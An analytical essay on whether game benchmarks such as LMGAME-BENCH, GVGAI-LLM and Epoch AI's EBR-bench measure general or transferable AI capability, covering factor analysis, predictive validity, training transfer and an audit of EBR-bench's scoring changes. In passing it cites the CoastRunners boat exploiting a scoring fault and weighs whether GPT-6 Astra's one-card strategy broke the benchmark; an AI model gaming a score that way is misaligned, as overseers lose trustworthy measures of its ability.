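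A shared harness is a more serious problem, because its effect may disappear outside the test. In LMGAME-BENCH, OpenAI's o3 writes notes on past mistakes for every model's memory. A model that uses these notes poorly could do badly in all the games. Desai and colleagues show how much test conditions can matter. On four benchmarks sensitive to answer format, their model rankings correlated at only 0.25 with those from an earlier project that ran the same tests with different prompts. On ten other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.74.

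Knowledge of games could also be the common factor. A model that has read more about games would know to keep the largest tile in a corner in *2048* and to avoid pushing boxes against walls in *Sokoban*. Its scores on famous games would be consistent with each other but would be weak evidence of how well it would do in a new one.

Scores on different games may also correlate without a single cause. In an old alternative to general intelligence, which Krakauer traces to Thomson in 1916, each test draws on many small abilities, and tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose two games each depend equally on six independent skills and have four in common, such as reading the screen and remembering moves. Their scores would correlate at 4/6, or 0.67, which is about the average correlation in LMGAME-BENCH. Factor analysis of such scores would find a common factor even though no general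 ability exists.

Testers can separate some of these explanations by running the same models with several harnesses and on several kinds of games:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Release date or size | Correlations shrink among models of similar age and size |
| Shared harness | Correlations shrink when each game uses a different harness |
| Knowledge of games | Famous games agree with each other but not with new ones |
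| A few shared skills | Correlations shrink between games with fewer skills in common |
| A broad ability | Correlations stay high in all these comparisons |

Even a common factor that passed all these tests would describe how models differ, not how capable any of them is. If every model in the GVGAI-LLM table won half as often, the correlations would stay the same. A single factor fits the scores of the nine language models there very well, but none of them won any attempt at *Boulderdash*. To claim general capability, a tester also needs evidence that the model performs well on a wide range of tasks.

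### Ranking agents with a common factor

A common factor can still be useful even if nobody knows what causes it. Krakauer discusses the view that general intelligence is an index, a number that, like a price index, summarises a system without causing anything in it. Someone choosing between two agents for games like those in the suite may only need to know which is likely to do better.

Item response theory is well suited to this job. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo explain that once testers have estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each game, they can place a new agent on the same scale without starting again. They can also choose the agent's next game based on its result on the last one, to avoid wasting attempts on games that are far too easy or too hard. Unlike a simple ranking, the scale shows how far apart two agents are.

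The scale needs regular checks because difficulty and discrimination depend on the agents used to estimate them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend re-estimating both when the population of agents has changed a lot. For example, a scale based on search programs would rate *Aliens* as easy and *Escape* as hard, but most of the language models in Li and colleagues' table that won any attempts did better in *Escape* than in *Aliens*.

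## Do game scores predict performance outside games?

If game scores reflect general capability, they should help predict how well new models do at other work, such as programming or controlling a robot. A correlation between scores on different games can't establish this, because it might reflect skills that are useful only in games. Testers have to use game scores to predict new models' results on other work, then compare those predictions with the actual results.

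### The predictive test

1. Choose the outside task and its measure of success before looking at any results. A tester who tries 20 unrelated tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" link by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰).
2. Using existing models, fit one formula that predicts the outside result from release date and a general benchmark index, and a second formula that also uses the game score.
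3. Apply both formulas to models released later.
4. Compare the errors. The game score adds evidence only if the second formula predicts better.

Psychologists call this kind of improvement incremental validity. It can be tiny even when the game score looks like a good predictor on its own. Suppose results on the outside task correlate at *r*₁ = 0.85 with the general index and at *r*₂ = 0.70 with the game score. By itself, the game score explains 0.70² = 49% of the variation between models. The share that both explain together depends on *r*₁₂, the correlation between the game score and the index:

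explained = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

| Correlation between game score and index | Explained by the index alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 82.3% |

In the first row, a buyer who already knows the index learns almost nothing from the game score.

Cheap question-and-answer tests may be a strong baseline even for predicting how well agents perform. *PACE* (2026) argues that SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which simpler tests also measure. A selection of questions from those tests might therefore predict agents' results. If so, games would have to improve on that prediction to justify their cost.

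### When two tests of validity disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran a test of this kind on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. The data come from a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and cover 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

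In the structural test, a factor analysis, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own once the effect of release date was removed. One dominant factor accounted for most of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from other information. The errors are in standard deviations:

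| Basis of the prediction | Typical error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

Three factors predicted better than a single average did, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The benchmarks therefore contain information that is lost in a single average.

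The two tests give different results mainly because they have different thresholds. The structural test keeps a second factor only if it captures more variation than one from random data of the same size. On a scale where each benchmark contributes 1, the second factor reached 0.91 before the date adjustment, while random data reached up to 1.57. With only 96 configurations, a small but real factor would fail this test. The predictive test requires only a reliable reduction in error, even a small one.

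The predictive result is less secure than its interval suggests. The three factors improved predictions with two linear methods but made them worse with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu points out that the tree methods also fitted the data worse. But the analysis plan set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, not the prediction method.

Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation, so any score that rises with each generation of models, including a game score, will correlate with many outside tasks even if it adds no information beyond timing and scale. A game suite that doesn't form a factor of its own may still be useful for prediction.

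The size of the gain may not apply to games, because the leaderboard has none. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the prediction could also use the other three economic benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well academic benchmarks alone would have predicted it. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic work.

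Zhu's test measures how well other benchmarks predict an economic one, but not whether the economic benchmark adds information that the others lack. For a game suite, it matters more whether the scores add information, and finding out requires results on an outside task.

### Describing a game by its demands

A game score is more likely to predict performance on another task if the game and the task require similar abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare those requirements. *Nature* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*), but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

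The method has three steps:

1. A language model rates every question on 18 demands, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.
2. The tester runs a model on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. For each demand, the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other demands from interfering, the calculation at each level leaves out questions on which any other demand is higher.
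3. A statistical program learns to predict from the ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, whether the model will get a new question right.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models, including GPT-4o and o1, all of which have since been superseded. They measured the accuracy of the program's predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

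The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks that the program had not seen. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, though many predictions are still wrong at 0.75.

These figures measure how well the method predicts which questions a model will get right, using that model's results on thousands of other questions. They don't show that the method can predict which of two new models will be better at a job outside games.

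#### Sokoban as an example

Here is how the method might describe two levels of *Sokoban* for one model. All the numbers are invented, and the table shows only five of the 18 demands.

| Demand | Small level, one box | Large level, many boxes | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Attention and search | 1 | 3 | 3.8 |
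| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Volume of work | 1 | 4 | 3.3 |

The model should usually solve the small level, because its abilities exceed all of that level's demands. It will probably fail the large one, which requires more spatial reasoning than it has and more work than it can usually do without a mistake. Its weakness at understanding other minds makes no difference on either level.

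The length of a level matters a great deal in games, because small risks of a mistake add up. To find out whether a low score comes from length or from poor spatial reasoning, a tester could add a short level with difficult geometry and a long level with easy geometry.

The reason a model fails at a game would change the prediction for tasks outside it. If the model fails because of spatial reasoning, it may also struggle to plan how to load a lorry, but the failure is weak evidence about how well it summarises a contract. If it fails because of the volume of work, it may struggle with any long task.

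#### Can this work for agents?

The published method has been applied to few tasks that resemble games. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks require dynamic interaction, and their questions cover only a narrow range of spatial reasoning. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies the method to jobs, adds that long-term planning and tool use are under-represented.

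That paper notes that the profiles describe models on their own, not agents. For example, a program that tracks what the model can no longer see removes part of the demand on the model. The ratings for a game would therefore have to describe the game as the harness presents it. *Sokoban* would need separate ratings for a version shown as a picture and one given as a list of coordinates.

Researchers have rated interactive tasks by their demands before. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses 51 scenarios from a competition between groups of agents, each marked yes or no for 16 demands on cooperation. Its analysis keeps only the demands that were associated with lower scores. That makes sense if a demand should make a task harder, but it also fits the list to these particular results, so the remaining demands need to be checked on new scenarios.

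### What training on games changes

Another line of research trains a model on games and then tests it on something else.

#### Reasoning gains from 100 game tasks

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 100 game tasks shown as grids of text symbols. They then tested it three times on each of 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. For comparison, they trained two more copies of the model with the same method, one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 coding problems.

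| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Games | 63.5% |
| Maths | 62.3% |
| Code | 59.0% |

The 7.4-point gain over the untrained model is substantial, and it isn't limited to the game-like problems in Reasoning Gym. With a shorter limit on answer length, accuracy on the non-game problems rose from 48.5% to 58.1%.

The lead over maths training is much less certain. It is 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.0, but that interval accounts only for the choice of test problems and random variation between attempts. Each kind of training was run only once, and a second run could easily reverse such a small lead. Maths training was also ahead at the two shortest answer limits.

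The maths copy may also have been at a disadvantage because it practised on 100 fixed problems, while the game tasks kept producing new situations. A fairer control would keep generating new maths problems.

Part of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. The untrained model hit the limit in 22.6% of its attempts, compared with 6.5% after game training. Maths and code training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this alone doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

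On harder outside tests, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear benefit:

| Test | Before game training | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena (competition maths) | 78.6% | 78.4% | −0.1 (−2.5 to 2.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 9.6% | 7.2% | −2.4 (−4.8 to 0.0) |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 8.0% | 8.9% | +0.9 (−1.6 to 3.3) |

#### Sokoban, Tetris and stacking blocks

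The transfer from *Sokoban* to *Tetris* in *LMGAME-BENCH* was patchy, and so were the effects outside games. These are the success rates, in per cent, of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and the two game-trained copies on other tasks:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on *Sokoban* | Trained on *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
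| Blocksworld, as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The paper presents the gains on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, as evidence that planning skills transferred. But all three versions of the puzzle pose the same kind of planning problem, and *Sokoban* training helped only when the blocks appeared as a list or a grid. The model may mainly have become better at reading compact layouts, which is useful but narrower than planning.

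A control copy trained only on GSM8K improved at school maths but gained little or nothing in *Sokoban*, *Tetris* or Blocksworld. This supports the view that the *Sokoban* copy's gains depended on the content of its training, since training on other material did not produce them.

The WebShop result depends heavily on the prompt. The untrained model scored 7.0% when the prompt told it to write out its thoughts in a set format, and 37.9% when it didn't. Removing that instruction helped far more than *Sokoban* training did. Without the written thoughts, the two *Sokoban*-trained versions scored 41.8% and 43.8%. With 256 test cases, these gains of four to six points over the untrained model could be luck.

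#### Other training studies

*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on simple arcade games such as *Snake* improved its reasoning about problems with pictures, including maths problems. Training on two games together helped more consistently than training on either one alone.

*Stratagem* (2026) reports gains in maths, general reasoning and coding from training a model on games it plays against itself. Its method gives extra reward for abstract reasoning that might apply elsewhere, because a model can also win with tricks that work in only one game. The gains are therefore evidence that playing games with this extra reward helps, but they don't show that play alone would.

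### Why training gains don't validate game scores

A training experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself, but using game scores to predict other abilities means comparing different models, whose scores may differ because of their size, their harness or how much their developers trained them on games. Training on games could improve every model's performance on other tasks even if the models with the highest game scores are not the best at those tasks.

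In one small example, the GlyphBench experiment, game training raised the model's average result on new rounds of the 100 tasks from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. There is no sign that this improvement carried over to repairing software. The trained version solved 7.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 9.6% for the untrained version, though that difference could be chance.

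Training on games can make game scores worse predictors of performance outside games. If a developer trains a model heavily on games, it may gain 30 points in games and two points elsewhere. A formula fitted to models without such training would then greatly overestimate the model's performance outside games.

### Comparisons with coding, computer use and robots

The formulas in LMGAME-BENCH predict game ranks from coding and other benchmarks, not the other way round. If maths and coding scores really did predict *Sokoban* ranks almost perfectly, the ranks would add little information to those scores.

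VideoGameBench suggests a link between game performance and robotics but does not test it. Epoch AI compares board-game scores with its general capability index, which is a baseline for forecasts rather than a task outside games. None of this evidence adequately tests whether game scores improve forecasts of programming, computer use or robot control, so that idea remains a hypothesis.

An adequate test would have to keep the harness fixed, because the same model can get very different game scores under different harnesses. In the survival game *Craftax*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the map in three forms. It averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of symbols, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with a list of coordinates. A formula that predicted performance outside games from these scores would give three different predictions for the same model.

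The test would also need many more models than most game studies include. If the game score had a correlation of 0.3 with the outside result after adjusting for the general index, a tester would need about 86 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual approximation. For a correlation of 0.5, the tester would need about 30. With the 13 models in LMGAME-BENCH, the correlation would have to be about 0.73 for the same chance of detection.

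Zhu's leaderboard data include 89 different base models with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Running one game suite on those models with the same harness would be nearly enough for a first test. The tester could fit the formulas on the older models and check them on the newer ones, using a non-game task that isn't part of the index.

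## Earthborne Rangers: one benchmark checked from claim to score

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that leading models didn't get better at the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, however often they played it. By October, some did. Both the models and the test, called EBR-bench, had changed in between. Epoch AI had revised how it calculated the score, how much of the game's history a model could see, and which cards the model could play.

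### The claim and the score

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* presents the game as a proxy for the ability to "learn on the job". The player builds a deck, explores a wilderness, and uses the cards to deal with creatures and obstacles. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models have probably not memorised it, and because it requires very little spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part tested.

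Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), links the game to jobs on the grounds that a new job and a new game both involve figuring something out from scratch. That is plausible, but the report has no data on whether models that learn this game also learn other work.

An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. Each playthrough has 21 possible objectives, such as missions and rewards, and the agent has to discover what they are. The first eight playthroughs are for learning. The score is the better of the last two:

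score = 100 × max(*s*₉, *s*₁₀) / 21

An agent that reaches 7 objectives in the ninth playthrough and 10 in the tenth scores 10/21, or 47.6%. Epoch AI now repeats the whole procedure five times for each model.

As in GameWorld, counting the best attempt raises scores, and here it favours agents with inconsistent results. An agent that is equally likely to reach 6 or 10 objectives on each attempt averages 9 when the better of two attempts counts, while one that always reaches 8 still scores 8.

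The default harness gives the model the rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map, a pathfinder and a folder for notes. Compaction summarises long conversations, so the model needs its notes to keep specific facts.

### Playing well is not the same as learning

A strong player could reach 15 objectives on both the first and tenth attempts, and so score high without showing any learning.

The July results showed a milder version of this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below one expert's score of 20 objectives.

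The record of play helps explain why. In this game, damage takes the form of "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who avoids fatigue therefore gets more turns:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The agents also experimented very little, so some of their failure to learn came from not trying. There are 32 basic deck types, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, but each model used one type in 50% to 100% of its learning playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to get to the ones that counted.

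Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player, which served as a substitute for good notes. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking wasn't the whole problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the agents had trouble turning general advice into moves.

### Ten playthroughs compared with two

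On 27 July, Epoch AI added a direct measure of learning. It runs the same model again with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference:

learning score = result with ten playthroughs − result with two

Here are two invented agents, with results in objectives:

| Agent | Ten playthroughs | Two playthroughs | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
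| A | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 |

A is the better player and would lead the leaderboard, but only B benefited from practice.

Epoch AI uses a separate run for comparison, in which the agent has a reason to do its best from the start. If the first and last playthroughs of a single run were compared instead, an agent that sensibly used its early playthroughs to experiment would score badly in them, and its later recovery would look like learning. The agent can still learn something between the first and second playthroughs of the separate run, so the learning score measures the benefit of eight more playthroughs.

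At the time of an outside audit in July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three.

If results typically vary by three objectives from run to run and there are five runs of each length, the difference between the two averages has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 objectives. A gain of two or three could then be luck, but a gain of five probably isn't. The benchmark's page has no intervals for these gains and doesn't identify the setting in which Opus 5.5 gained five. Epoch AI tests models in several settings, so the largest gain may also be partly luck.

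The newest result is stronger. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That claim is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain, unless that gain came from a non-default setting or a different way of measuring improvement.

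The agent practises and is tested on the same five days, so even a large gain may be specific to those days. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes another benchmark that measures initial ability and improvement separately, then tests whether the improvement holds when the environment changes. EBR-bench could do something similar by testing agents on later days of the full campaign, which lasts 20 to 25 days.

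### The human study

The launch report based its human baseline on one experienced player's recollections. Epoch AI then ran a study from 15 July to 15 August 2026. It recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Two dropped out, and Epoch AI excluded their results.

Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Reaching 10 objectives in a scored playthrough added 25% to their pay, and reaching 15 added another 25%. Epoch AI labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", which shows how weak the models were at the time.

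People played under conditions close to those for the agents. They had ten playthroughs, the same information and a text interface to the same game software, though theirs had colours and boxes to make it easier to read. Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. They could stop early if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would count.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 human baselines and criticises the field for weak methods and poor documentation. Epoch AI's documentation is good, but 13 people from the creators' own networks are a weak basis for claims about people in general. Some of them already knew the game, so the human average reflects earlier experience as well as what people learned during the study.

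Epoch AI couldn't calculate human learning the same way as AI learning, because it can start a fresh copy of a model for the two-playthrough run, but a person who has played ten times can't become a beginner again. So for people, it subtracted the better of their first two results from the better of their two scored results.

This may exaggerate human learning, because people knew that their first playthroughs didn't count. Someone who could reach five objectives at first might reach only three while exploring. If they then finish with 12, the measured gain is nine objectives instead of seven. Epoch AI replies that beginners would score low anyway, and that its review of the gameplay found that people tried earnestly from the start. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out some bias.

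Experienced participants could bias the result the other way, because someone who starts at 18 objectives can gain at most three. The same ceiling will lower models' learning scores as their first attempts improve.

### The card that Epoch AI banned

In September, GPT-6 Astra bypassed much of the game by using one card to avoid most of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. It got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises the results. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had exploited it fully.

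On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". It acknowledged that using the card was legitimate and that the best human participant had used it too.

The obvious objection is that Epoch AI changed the test after a model succeeded at it. Astra completed the objectives, unlike the boat in *CoastRunners*, which exploited a fault in the scoring. Much of learning a card game is also finding strong cards that others have overlooked. Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch AI's own newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, even called Astra's approach "a creative way to break" the benchmark.

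The ban removed evidence of learning if Astra worked out how to use the card over several playthroughs, since that is the kind of learning the benchmark is supposed to detect. If Astra saw the trick immediately in the card list, it was playing well without needing practice. Allowing the card and comparing ten playthroughs with two would help show which happened.

The ban is still defensible, since a test on which the best model usually gets full marks can't measure further progress. Readers need scores both with and without the card, and Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models with it allowed, although those results won't appear on the leaderboard.

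The ban also makes comparisons less even. The human study ended before it, so the leaderboard compares models that can't use the card with a top human who did. Epoch AI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without the card, but older models keep their old scores. It found no significant effect of the ban on several models other than Astra, but with five or ten runs per model, this check could miss a difference of one or two objectives.

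### How context settings changed the scores

In August, Epoch AI compared two limits on how long a conversation could get before compaction. The lower limit was 250,000 tokens, and the higher one was about 90% of what the model could take in. The last column converts the published differences into objectives:

| Model | Effect of the lower limit, in points | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
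| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Moving both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the higher memory limit to the lower one changes the gap between them by 25.2 points, or 5.3 objectives. That is slightly more than the largest learning gain reported in October, so changing one memory setting can matter as much as eight playthroughs of practice.

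Epoch AI has handled this in different ways, and it also changed other rules:

| Version (2026) | Score | Context limit |
|---|---|---|
| v1, 1 July | Average of the last 20% of playthroughs | 250,000 tokens |
| v2, 27 July | Better of the last two | About 90% of the maximum |
| v3, 11 August | Better of the last two | Both limits, with the better result counting |
| v4, 22 September | Better of the last two, with the card banned | 250,000 tokens, except for Fable models |

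Scores from v1 aren't comparable with later ones. Many v3 scores remain on the leaderboard, and they have a small advantage because each is the better of two noisy results. The Fable exception gives the Fable models the setting that suits them best, which is fair if the aim is to show what each model can do. But it also means that comparisons between Fable and other models partly reflect a difference in settings.

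### What the auditors recommended

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review v1. Epoch AI reports that the auditors found no particular flaws in the game tasks and called the benchmark "extremely well constructed". They concluded that it "may measure continual learning", but that its setup kept models from showing what they could do. They gave no overall verdict because their review format wasn't yet standardised.

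They also found a bug in the game software. Epoch AI fixed it on 27 August, after the human study had ended, and hasn't described its effect on scores.

| Recommendation | Epoch AI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents without notes or compaction | Addressed with the two-playthrough runs | Models compact several times per playthrough, so switching it off is impractical |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined | Keeping notes in order is part of the ability |
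| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined after trying 18 | Little effect for the extra cost |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit the game | Declined | Coping with compaction is part of the ability |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, though Epoch AI found the idea compelling | Users will mostly have the developer's own method |

The two-playthrough runs only partly address the first recommendation. They reduce practice and note-taking together, so they show whether more practice helps but not whether notes are the reason. Epoch AI could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model one agent's finished notes and two playthroughs. If the copy did as well as the agent that wrote the notes, the notes would account for the gain.

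Declining the advice on notes and warnings is consistent with Epoch AI's narrower aim of finding out how models perform "out of the box". Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. A low learning score therefore shows that the agent didn't learn under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to learn.

### What the game adds to a general index

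Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. EBR-bench's page plots its scores against this index, alongside the scores the index predicts. If the index predicts that a model will reach 9 objectives and it reaches 12, the difference of three is information that the index alone doesn't provide.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on the index. Based on the index alone, we would expect both to get the same EBR-bench score. A large gap would be new information, except that it could reflect Fable's higher context limit, which added 2.5 objectives to Fable 5's score. The index has a similar problem because it draws partly on outside results, which generally come from different harnesses, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes.

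The plot also uses the overall score rather than the learning score, so a model could beat its prediction just by being good at card games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a card-based video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Some of the rise on EBR-bench may come from the same improvement.

Plotting learning scores against the index would be a better test of what the game adds. If the two rise together, a reader who knows a model's index score learns little more from its learning score. Fable 5.2, one of the three models that Ou singles out for learning, also set an index record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is consistent with learning in the game tracking general capability, but one model is not enough evidence to show that it does.

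### Three sentences about the score

A careful reader could write these two:

- "Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, leading models have on average scored above the median of a small group of human testers on the first five days of *Earthborne Rangers*."
- "By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, which suggests that practice helped it at this game."

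The evidence does not support this one:

- "Claude Opus 5.5 can learn a new job from experience as well as a person can."
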